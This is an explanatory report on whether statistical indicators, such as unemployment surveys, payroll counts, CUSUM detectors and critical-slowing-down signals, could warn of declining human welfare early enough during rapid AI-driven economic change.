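# Early warning signs of falling human welfare during rapid AI change, and whether they would come in time

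## What would count as a decline and what makes a warning early

Human welfare means how well people's lives go: whether they have work and enough to live on, are healthy and reasonably satisfied, and have courts, schools and governments that function. Public agencies track it through regular statistics such as the unemployment rate, household surveys and death records. An early warning sign is a measurement that moves while there is still time to prevent or limit the harm. Economists have long looked for such signs ahead of recessions, when output and jobs fall together. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) raises a harder problem because welfare could fall while the economy grows.

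Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, usually rises along with jobs and pay, since firms need people to produce things. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), a conceptual paper with no measurements, describes how AI could weaken that link. If machines do a large share of the work, wages stop being a reliable way of sharing out what the economy makes. Prices also become a poorer guide to welfare, since a nearly free digital service may do people a great deal of good while an expensive monopolised one harms them. And an AI system that recommends and persuades can create the wants it then satisfies, so rising purchases are weaker evidence that buyers are better off.

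Milder mismatches between measures are common. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, but *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that about 178,000 people left the workforce that month, and that hourly wages had risen 3% over a year in which prices rose 3.7%. An average hour of work therefore bought roughly 0.7% less than a year before. AI isn't needed to explain any of this. But a person who watched only the unemployment rate would have missed the fall in real pay, so somebody has to choose in advance which measures to watch and estimate how soon each would move.

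### What to measure

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what welfare consists of. One tradition measures it by resources, in practice income adjusted for prices. Income is easy to count and leaves people to choose how to spend it, but two people on the same income can live very differently if one is disabled or has no doctor within reach. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which defines welfare by what a person is able to do and be. Ruan's theory belongs largely to this tradition. The difficulty with the capability approach is that someone must choose the list of capabilities and their weights. A third approach is to ask people how satisfied they are or how they feel. That avoids an expert's list, but people get used to bad circumstances and their answers shift with the wording of the question.

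If an office closes and the state replaces every worker's pay in full, nobody has lost anything on the income view. On the capability view the workers may have lost something, because work also gives people skills, status, company and bargaining power, as Ruan points out, and the payments don't replace those. Surveys might or might not show a decline. A government doesn't need to settle which view is right to get early warning, since it can track all three kinds of measure and investigate cases where they diverge.

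GDP can't show whether welfare is falling either. It is a total that doesn't show who receives what, and it includes investment that households don't consume. For example, data center investment has climbed sharply during the AI boom, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). That spending adds to GDP, minus whatever the country imports for it. The paper also finds that demand for memory chips and other inputs, along with higher software prices, has raised headline inflation, which affects every household.

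Lists of what to track instead tend to be long. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) includes employment, inequality, social cohesion and even human survival. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) adds meaning, dignity and ecological health, and treats rising loneliness or distress as a possible sign that AI systems are meeting narrow goals at people's expense. Four groups cover most of what public statistics can follow:

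- Work: whether people can find jobs, for how many hours, and how easily they could find another.
- Material living standards: what wages and household incomes buy, and whether families can pay for housing, food and debts.
- Health and life satisfaction: death rates, mental illness, and how people rate their own lives.
- Working institutions: whether the state can raise revenue, deliver services and respond to its citizens.

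Meaning and dignity matter too, but nobody publishes monthly figures for them, and a warning needs past figures to compare against. Institutions are on the list because health and incomes are likely to suffer later if tax revenue or the courts fail.

A welfare decline here means a sustained worsening (more than one bad month) in at least one of the four groups, for a whole population or a sizeable part of it.

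### The average, the minority and the not-yet-poor

An average can rise even as a sizeable part of the population becomes worse off. If 100 people have equal incomes, and AI raises 70 of those incomes by 10% and cuts the other 30 by 15%, average income rises by 2.5%.

One remedy is to adjust the average for inequality. *GAGI* (2026) proposes a version of GDP per head adjusted by the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). A regulator could compute it from public data and use it as a trigger, committing in advance to respond when it crosses a set level. The paper acknowledges that such measures are not new. Sen's simple version multiplies average income by one minus the Gini. In the example above, the Gini rises from 0 to about 0.05, so the adjusted figure falls by nearly 3% while the plain average rises.

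Sen's adjusted figure is an improvement, but it can still hide losses to a small group. If only 10 people in 100 lose 15% while the other 90 gain 10%, the average rises by 7.5% and Sen's adjusted figure by about 5%, so neither shows that anyone lost. Finding those ten people means looking at occupations, ages and regions separately. Such losses are a realistic concern. *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (Central Banking, 2026) reports that in November 2026 economists told the Federal Reserve's Kevin Warsh that white-collar workers may face a "China shock". The phrase refers to the loss of US factory jobs after imports from China surged, which hit some towns very hard while shoppers across the country got cheaper goods.

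People can also lose security or influence before they consume any less. A copywriter whose trade has stopped hiring may earn and spend as much as she did last year, but she could no longer replace her job if she lost it. Workers have influence through strike threats because employers need them, and governments have reason to listen to people whose taxes and labour they depend on. Some researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Spending and income data would not show these losses at this early stage, when a warning would be most useful.

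### The basic terms

**Transformative AI** is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within years. Software that took over most office work in most firms would qualify. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four earlier definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Two of the four, including Holden Karnofsky's from 2016, define it by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. That comparison specifies the size of the change but not its speed. Britain's Industrial Revolution ran from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, so the same amount of change within ten years would give statisticians and everyone else about a tenth of the time.

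A **leading indicator** moves before the harm it is meant to reveal, a **coincident indicator** moves during it, and a **lagging indicator** moves after it. Job advertisements may fall before anyone loses pay, payrolls shrink as jobs are lost, and deaths from despair or neglect come later. The labels depend on the harm, so unemployment is a lagging indicator of a hiring freeze but may be a leading indicator of missed mortgage payments.

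**Lead time** is the time between a usable warning and the point at which the harm is severe or hard to reverse. If benefit claims give a clear signal in March and the affected households will run out of savings in September, the lead time is six months. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to do so. Plenty of serious harm falls short of that strict test, so a warning that comes before a change is irreversible may still come too late for many people.

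The **labour share** is the part of national or business income that workers receive as wages and benefits. A firm with an income of 100 that pays its staff 60 has a labour share of 60%. If its income grows to 120 and pay stays at 60, the share falls to 50% without anyone taking a pay cut.

**AI exposure** is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do, or how many of them people already use AI for. Translators, for example, score high and roofers score low. Ruan stresses that exposure describes a technological possibility and does not predict adoption or job loss. A highly exposed worker may get more done rather than lose work.

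**Attribution** means showing that AI, rather than something else, caused a change. One common method is to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a mid-2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), finds that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of US workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were the main cause of rising unemployment, we would expect a larger rise among the most exposed workers. SIEPR interprets the figures as a sign of a generally softening labour market.

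The comparison is imperfect. The exposure scores date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the unemployment rate excludes people who give up looking for work. Timing can also mislead. Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations fell from around 2022. ChatGPT was released that November, but the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March. SIEPR cites two papers which find that hiring in exposed occupations began falling after the rate rises started and before ChatGPT appeared. Firms had also over-hired during the pandemic, and remote work may have made juniors less attractive to train.

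### Four points on which to judge an indicator

A useful indicator should change well before the harm occurs and have a short publication lag (the time between the period it describes and its first release). It should also pick up small changes and help show whether AI is the cause, but few measures do well on all four criteria.

The US payroll count for November 2026, for example, came out on 4 December, only days after the month ended. But it gives little advance warning, because by the time payrolls shrink, firms have already cut jobs or stopped filling them. It is also unreliable for small changes. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and that the same release took 78,000 jobs off the earlier figures for September and October. With revisions that large, next month's could easily turn the reported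 loss of 6,000 into a gain.

The job count gives almost no indication of what caused the slowdown. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects it with high interest rates and inflation. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" because, in his view, almost everyone who wants a job has one and a shrinking workforce leaves few people to hire. An AI explanation would fit the headline number about equally well.

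The four points also conflict with each other. Anyone who reacts to small, early movements will catch more declines but also raise more false alarms, meaning warnings that no decline follows. Waiting for a larger movement, or for proof that AI is responsible, reduces false alarms but leaves less lead time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

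### Years to adjust, or not

How bad that dilemma is depends on how fast the transformation happens. SIEPR notes that a three-year transformation and a twenty-year one are fundamentally different policy problems, and well-informed people disagree about which to expect.

The case for slow change comes chiefly from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argues that different limits apply to the speed of each. A model may improve in months, but a hospital or law firm still has to learn what it is good for, reorganise its work and satisfy its regulators, so the large economic effects would take decades, as they did with electricity. A later essay in their newsletter of the same name warns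 against confusing access with use. It reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT users got slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of them used one on any given day. If this is right, each stage produces measurable signs before most workers feel the effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect profound change. They think no one can predict AI's social effects even three to five years ahead, so they want institutions that can react quickly. They also say their thesis is most likely to fail if there is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, repeats that the framework holds unless such a discontinuity occurs, and adds that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

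The opposing camp expects that discontinuity. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, ending in systems that would make the slow view's arguments about limits irrelevant. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from late 2025, both sides agree that until AI can do virtually everything top humans can, people who lose one task can probably switch to another. Past that point, AI would be better at switching too. The historical pattern of new work replacing old would then fail, and years of reassuring figures would be a poor guide to the next year. Outsiders would also have trouble seeing that point approach. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that real-time indicators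 of rapid capability gains are missing, and that the AI companies themselves are best placed to measure the early signs.

The joint statement offers a rough test, since both camps expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not yet discover new science independently. The expectation about science looks less secure. Carollo and colleagues write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research, citing as one example the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The expectation about jobs is holding so far, but because both camps shared it, this doesn't yet show which of them is right.

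In December 2026, US unemployment is low, but hiring has stalled and the workforce has shrunk by a million people in a year. AI capabilities are advancing fast, though the economists who spoke to Warsh described the use of AI as "wide but shallow". Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, found that the effects on the labour market were small and mixed, and judged that most of the transition is probably still to come.

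## The delay between a change and a response

If AI transforms the economy within years, the harm it does will depend partly on how long people take to notice and respond. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), the economist Milton Friedman divided the delay in responding to ordinary booms and slumps into three lags: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. For harm from AI, it helps to divide the delay more finely, because collecting statistics, spotting a trend in them and finding its cause each take time. The months in this example are invented.

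| Stage | What has to happen | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Harm becomes measurable | Enough people lose work or income for a survey to register it | 3 |
| Publication | An agency collects, checks and releases the figures | 1 |
| Recognition | Analysts agree that several bad figures make a trend | 6 |
| Attribution | Researchers establish how far AI is the cause | 6 |
| Decision | A government chooses a measure | 4 |
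| Effect | The measure starts to help people | 4 |

The total delay, D, is the sum of all the stages, which is 24 months in this example. The first three stages take ten months and make up the recognition lag, which is the time between the start of a decline and general agreement that it is happening.

If the harm doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) over a delay of D months. With a delay of 24 months, harm that doubles every 12 months grows to 4 times its original size, and harm that doubles every 6 months grows to 16 times. If 10,000 people were out of work at the start, 40,000 would be out of work when help arrives in the first case and 160,000 in the second. Cutting the delay by T months halves the final figure, so shortening the delay helps most when the harm is growing fast.

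The formula applies only to the early phase of a decline, because an occupation has a limited number of workers to lose. It also treats D as fixed, although a faster-growing harm can be measured sooner. Faster growth shortens the first few stages but does little to shorten the time a legislature needs to pass a law.

### Which stages can be shortened

Friedman's answer was to make responses automatic. Unemployment insurance removes the recognition lag because it pays people who lose their jobs whether or not anyone has recognised a downturn, and good administration can make the wait for payment very short. Automatic payments can also skip attribution, because the claimant has lost a job whatever the cause. Removing the six months of attribution from the example cuts the growth in harm from 16 times to 8 when T = 6. But skipping attribution works only where the right response is the same for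 every cause. A retraining scheme that steers people away from jobs that AI is about to take over depends on knowing what AI is doing.

Friedman thought little could be done about the last lag. He suspected that the measures governments can take fastest are often the slowest to work. A central bank can buy bonds at once, but the effect on jobs comes late. Public works take a long time to organise, but then employ people almost immediately. He called this analysis highly conjectural. He also warned that if the lags were long and variable enough, help could arrive after a recovery had begun and make the economy less stable.

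Public health agencies already time the stages of their response to outbreaks. The 7-1-7 target is to detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within 1 day, and complete the first response within another 7 days. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 past health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median times were 6 days for detection, less than a day for notification, and 8 days for response. Only 11 of the 41 events met all three targets, and one went undetected for 157 days. The countries chose the events themselves, so these results may not hold for outbreaks in general.

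The dates also showed where delays occurred. Most obstacles to detection were in clinics and communities, where the most common problem was that health workers didn't suspect the disease. Obstacles to notification and response were most often at the district or state level. The World Health Organization has since made 7-1-7 a target in its 2025 work programme, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand.

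Measuring the delay between an economic change and the response to it would need an agreed starting date. For diseases that are always present, Bochner and colleagues measure the delay from when cases exceed the usual level by a preset amount. Without a similar rule for, say, the job-finding rate of young graduates, people could argue indefinitely about whether a response was late.

### What a survey is too small to see

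During the first stage people are already suffering, but statisticians can't yet distinguish their losses from chance variation in the data. Most labour statistics come from samples, and two samples from an unchanged population will give slightly different answers. The standard error measures how far a sample estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For a rate p in a simple random sample of n people, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

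Suppose a survey reaches 500 young workers and 5% of them are unemployed. The standard error of that rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 1 percentage point. If the survey reaches 500 different young workers a year later, the difference between the two results includes the chance error of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 1.4 points.

An analyst who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed will ignore any gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. For the analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power), the rise has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 3.9 points. Unemployment among these workers would therefore have to go from 5% to nearly 9% before the survey had an 80% chance of detecting the change. The rise needed is about 4.6 points after allowing for the fact that chance error grows with the unemployment rate.

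Surveys often draw households in clusters to save money, rather than taking a simple random sample. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 500 people chosen this way provide less information than 500 chosen independently. If this design doubled the variance, the 3.9 points would become 5.5.

The US Current Population Survey, which produces the unemployment rate, also interviews the same households several times. That makes estimates of monthly changes more precise. In an example for unemployed men, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) puts the standard error of a one-month change at 1.10 times that of a single month, compared with 1.41 times if the two samples were independent. But pooling months to get a larger sample of a small group helps less, because many of the same people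 are answering again. In the guide's example of Black employment, averaging three months cuts the standard error by only 14%, compared with 42% for three independent samples.

Even with a national sample of about 60,000 households a month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates*, the survey can miss small changes in unemployment. The Bureau's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* explains that a one-month change must reach about 0.21 points to be significant at the 90% level. Only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 were that large. A true rise of exactly 0.21 points would pass the test only about half the time, because chance would push the estimate below the threshold as often as above it. A rise would have to be about 0.32 points to be detected four times out of five.

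Comparisons between groups are less precise. In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic used the same survey to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with those who have no measured exposure. It estimated that this method could detect a gap of roughly 1 percentage point opening between their unemployment rates. Unemployment in the exposed group was about 3%, so a doubling to 6%, which Anthropic calls a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", should be detectable. A rise from 3% to 3.5% could easily be missed, though it would mean one more unemployed person for every six already unemployed.

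The people AI may affect first are even harder to track. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar 2025) points out that the survey's samples become small once researchers look at one age group in one kind of occupation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) instead uses records on millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP. Sampling error largely disappears at that scale, but ADP's clients may not be typical of all employers.

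A precise figure still has to be attributed to a cause, and Yank-Jacobs (2026) notes in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that economists often have to wait for more data to do this. The wait is shorter when the effect is large and sudden. Anthropic gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when unemployment jumped within weeks and few other explanations were plausible. Anthropic's method compares workers who are exposed to AI with workers who are not, so it would not detect a rise in unemployment that AI caused equally in both groups.

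### Fast alarms and false ones

One way to see small changes sooner is to add them up. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control. It keeps a running total S and updates it with each new figure:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − k)

Here z is how far the new figure lies above normal, in standard errors, and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. In normal times the allowance pulls S back towards zero, but S can't go below zero, so years of good figures can't offset a later decline. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises setting k at half the size of the shift one wants to detect.

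In the earlier example of 500 young workers, the normal unemployment rate is 5%, the standard error is 1 point, k = 0.5 and h = 5. Suppose the next six monthly figures are 6.2%, 5.9%, 6.8%, 6.1%, 6.9% and 6.6%. None is as much as 1.96 standard errors above normal, so an analyst who tested each month separately would report no significant change. The running total is 0.7, 1.1, 2.4, 3.0, 4.4 and then 5.5, so it exceeds h and triggers the alarm in the sixth month.

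JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives average waiting times for a detector with these settings. The right-hand column is for the older Shewhart chart, which tests each figure separately.

| Lasting shift, in standard errors | CUSUM: average figures until alarm | Shewhart: average figures until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |

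With monthly data, CUSUM would give a false alarm about once in 39 years and would catch a lasting 1-point rise among our young workers in about ten months. That is much better than waiting for a rise of nearly 4 points. A half-point rise would still take over three years to catch, though CUSUM would detect a harm that kept growing sooner than one that rose once and then stayed level.

The delay depends heavily on the threshold for raising an alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show this with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation, a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it also produces a false alarm at observation 112, long before the change.

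The same survey gives a formula for the shortest delay any method can achieve when false alarms are rare. It is approximately |log α| / I, where α is the false-alarm rate and I (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different the data look after the change. For a shift of d standard errors in normally distributed data, I = d²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. For a shift of half a standard error and one false alarm per 100 months, the formula gives a delay of 37 months. Allowing only one false alarm per 1,000 months adds another 18 months, for a total of 55.

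CUSUM is very hard to beat on this trade-off, and a slight variant of it is provably optimal by one worst-case standard. But the proof assumes independent observations and a known normal level, and economic data violate both assumptions. Seasons, business cycles and repeated interviews make one month resemble the last, and the normal unemployment rate of young workers drifts. A detector that ignores this will give more false alarms than JMP's table lists.

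### How far to believe an alarm

The chance that an alarm is correct depends partly on how common real declines are. This is true even of an indicator that seems very reliable, such as one that catches 90% of real declines and gives a false alarm in only 5% of quiet cases.

Suppose an agency monitors 2,000 local labour markets and 5% of them, or 100, are in decline. Its indicator sets off an alarm for 90 of those, and also for 5% of the 1,900 healthy markets, or 95. Of the 185 alarms, 90 are true, so an alarm raises the probability of a decline from 5% to about 49%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability to about 0.6%.

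The chance that an alarm is right depends heavily on the starting probability, which statisticians call the prior or the base rate. At a prior of 1%, the same alarm is right only 15% of the time, and at 20% it is right 82% of the time. This helps explain why well-informed people read the same AI jobs data so differently. Chandar says of his own work with Brynjolfsson and Chen on young workers that how closely readers end up agreeing with him depends on what they believed beforehand and how credible they find the evidence. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades can reasonably doubt an alarm that someone expecting rapid automation believes.

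If a second indicator is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first one's, alarms from both raise the probability from 5% to about 94%. But labour market indicators often share their errors. A rise in interest rates can reduce job advertisements, hiring and wage growth at once, and an analyst who counted these as three independent signs of harm from AI would be far too confident.

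A 49% chance of serious harm would justify paying for a larger survey or preparing a benefits office for more claims, though perhaps not rewriting the tax code.

### Critical slowing down

The methods described so far give a warning only after the level of some measure has changed. According to a theory from physics and ecology, systems with a tipping point show warning signs before that happens. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small push moves the system into a quite different state that may be hard to leave. A town might be such a system. It can lose one large employer and recover, but after several losses the shops close and young people leave, which drives out the remaining employers.

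According to the theory, a system approaching such a point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. This is critical slowing down. The simplest model of it is

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

where x is the distance from the normal level and φ is the share of this month's deviation that persists into the next. At φ = 0.5, about 6% of a shock remains after four months, and at φ = 0.9 about 66% does. Slow recovery also makes the fluctuations larger, because new shocks land before the old ones have faded. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent of the past, the variance V of x must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1 − φ²). At φ = 0.5 that is 1.33σ², and at φ = 0.9 it is 5.26σ², nearly four times as much from shocks of exactly the same size. As φ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit.

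An observer could therefore look for two symptoms, rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the resemblance between each figure and the one before it), without understanding how the system works. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the evidence for this. Experiments with lasers and nerve cells had confirmed the slowing down itself. One study of ancient climate records found that autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt shifts it examined. The variance of brain signals can increase minutes before an epileptic seizure. The evidence from financial markets was mixed, since some crashes followed rising volatility and others followed unusual calm.

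*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a later experiment that tested the idea on a whole lake. Researchers added top predators over three years until the food web reorganised, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. This is stronger evidence than a historical record, because the researchers chose the lake before they knew what would happen to it.

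Choosing cases because they collapsed is a problem in this field. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that some systems collapse after a run of random shocks, even though they were not approaching a tipping point. Such a run raises variance and autocorrelation just before the collapse. A researcher who studies only collapses will wrongly count these cases as successful warnings.

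False positives are common even when the theory's assumptions hold. In one simulation in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a test for rising variance that was set to catch 90% of real transitions also gave false alarms in 49% of cases without one. If the probability of a transition were 5% beforehand, such an alarm would raise it only to about 9%. Before some transitions, variance and autocorrelation fall instead of rising. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe this in systems whose range of stable states shrinks while the pull back towards the centre strengthens.

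Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested early warning signs on honey bees in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. They began with models of colony collapse in which slowing down should occur. In simulated records one year long, they found no lasting significant signal, however often they sampled. In far longer records, the signal took about 1,600 days, or more than four years, to appear. They then examined temperatures from ten real hives, five of which had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed. They scored each indicator from 0 to 1 on how well it separated these five hives from the others, with 0.5 being no better than chance. Variance scored 0.32 on daily data and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation scored below 0.5 on both. A simple fall in average temperature did best, at 0.57 and 0.66, though ten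 hives are too few for precise scores.

The most serious objection for AI may be speed. The theory assumes that pressure on a system builds slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. Scheffer and colleagues noted that a fast, permanent change in outside conditions comes without these warning signs. If a new AI model let thousands of firms automate the same job within a few months, fluctuations in the labour market wouldn't have time to grow and reveal its instability. It is also unclear whether jobs or incomes have a tipping point. They could decline steadily, with no critical slowing down to detect.

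Scheffer and colleagues describe the speed of recovery after a small disturbance as the most direct indicator of how close a tipping point is. In a labour market, researchers could measure this by following people after an ordinary layoff and recording how long they take to find comparable work. The measure would be useful even if no tipping point is near, because people are worse off if their search takes five months when it used to take three.

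## How fast and how accurately official statistics report

Measuring how long laid-off people take to find comparable work requires records that follow each person from one employer to the next. The United States has such records, but they come out four to six months late and don't include occupations. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Beech (2026) reviewed the federal sources on jobs and pay and found them fragmented, often late and hard to link to each other. In general, the more detailed sources take longer to come out.

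| US source | Publication lag | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance claims (weekly) | Under a week | People filing for benefits | People who are ineligible or don't apply |
| Household survey (monthly) | About 3 weeks | Unemployment by age, sex and race | Reliable figures for single occupations |
| Employer survey (monthly) | About 3 weeks | Jobs, hours and pay by industry | Occupations, ages, the self-employed |
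| Employer tax records (quarterly) | About 5 months | A nearly complete count of jobs | Occupations, the self-employed |
| Linked employer-employee records (quarterly) | 4–6 months | Each worker's pay and moves between employers | Occupations, hours |
| Occupational wages (annual) | About 6 months | Jobs and pay by occupation | Independent contractors |
| Income tax data (annual) | 1–2 years | Earnings, including contractors' | Hours, changes within the year |

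Unemployment insurance claims are the fastest official figures, but many people who lose work never file one. Independent contractors usually can't, and some employees don't know they qualify. In some years most unemployed Americans didn't apply.

The household survey counts people as unemployed whether or not they claim benefits, but only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), its release for October, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 7.1 million unemployed people and another 6.0 million who wanted a job but had not looked recently or could not start one.

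The most serious gap for tracking AI's effects is in data on occupation. If banks lay off their copywriters, the employer survey will show a small dip in finance jobs, which could disappear if the same banks hire other staff. The household survey records occupation, but its samples are too small to follow one trade from month to month. A growing number of states ask employers to add job titles and hours to their wage records, which would help. Federal surveys of AI use consist mostly of yes-or-no questions to firms, and nobody can link the answers to what happened to the firms' workers. Beech concludes that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market.

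If firms began laying off large numbers of copywriters in early January 2027, unemployment claims might rise within weeks, but the claims data would not indicate why. The monthly surveys would cover the layoffs in early February, and the tax records and linked records would follow in late summer. Income tax data would reach researchers in late 2028 or 2029, about two years after the layoffs began.

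Layoff notices are one official source that can give warning before jobs are lost, because federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. But the notices go to state and local governments rather than a federal agency, and they exclude remote workers, contractors and smaller firms.

### The margin of error on the job count

The employer survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with roughly 26% of all payroll jobs, but the Bureau still puts the 90% confidence interval for a monthly change at about 122,000 jobs either side of the estimate. For the reported loss of 6,000 jobs in November 2026, the range runs from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000. It includes the gain of 90,000 that economists had expected, so the survey result doesn't rule that gain out. Rainey's breakdown shows private employers adding 6,000 jobs and government losing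 12,000, but those changes are also far too small to be reliable. Even an earlier reported loss of 92,000 jobs was compatible with a gain of about 30,000, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED Blog.

Job losses are easier to detect over longer periods because a steady decline adds up faster than the noise does. A Bureau of Labor Statistics table shows that the information industry, which includes publishing, software and telecoms, lost 120,000 jobs in the year to September 2026, give or take 39,900. That averages 10,000 a month, which is less than the one-month margin of error of 15,200. Over the last three months, the industry lost 24,000 jobs, just outside the three-month margin of 23,600. The survey can therefore detect a decline at about this rate in one industry after about a quarter. Finance lost 107,000 jobs over the same year, give or take 46,000. Both industries employ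 many office workers whose tasks AI can do, but the job count doesn't show what caused either decline.

### Revisions

These margins cover only the chance error from taking a sample. They don't cover late replies, or employers who never reply at all.

The Bureau publishes its first estimate before many employers have answered. *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit of the jobs report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that in 2024 about 60% of the expected replies had arrived by the first release and about 90% by the third, two months later. The Bureau also recalculates its seasonal adjustments for each release. Revisions can raise or lower the earlier figures. The November 2026 release lowered the figures for the previous two months, but the October release had added 84,000 jobs to August and September.

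The Bureau makes a larger correction, the benchmark revision, each February. It adjusts its survey estimates to match the previous March's job count from employers' unemployment insurance tax records, which cover about 97% of jobs. According to GAO, the Bureau first reported that employment grew by 187,000 in July 2023, then revised this to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000. The last figure came out in February 2025, a year and a half after the first.

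In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) put the revision for the year to March 2026 at −79,000 jobs, or −0.1%. Baker's *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (2026) gives much larger downward revisions for the two previous years, −898,000 for the year to March 2025 and −598,000 for the year to March 2024. The −898,000 is seasonally adjusted, but the −79,000 is not. The unadjusted figure for the year to March 2025 is −862,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026).

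The survey overcounted job growth by 898,000 over twelve months in 2024–25, or about 75,000 jobs a month. Reported job growth averaged 48,000 a month in the year before October 2026. If the survey were still overcounting by as much, employment would be falling by about 27,000 a month while the published figures showed growth. The small preliminary revision is good evidence that the survey wasn't overcounting by that much up to March 2026, but it doesn't cover the months since.

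Analysts can get a partial answer sooner by comparing the survey with each quarter's tax records as they arrive. Berger (2026), in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, did this just before the August announcement, when the tax records reached only to December 2025. He thought a small upward revision most likely and a large downward one unlikely. The revision was small, as he expected, but downward. Preliminary revisions also change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated a downward revision of 911,000 jobs for March 2025, and the final revision was 49,000 smaller.

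Baker points out that large revisions usually come at turning points in the economy. The Bureau revised employment down by 902,000 in 2009, after the housing collapse, and up by 752,000 in 2006, at the peak of the boom. This is partly because a survey takes time to add new firms and remove closed ones. The Bureau fills the gap with a model of business openings and closures that has relied on past patterns, which are a poor guide when conditions change suddenly. A fast AI transformation would be such a change, so the job count could be least accurate at a time when people especially needed it.

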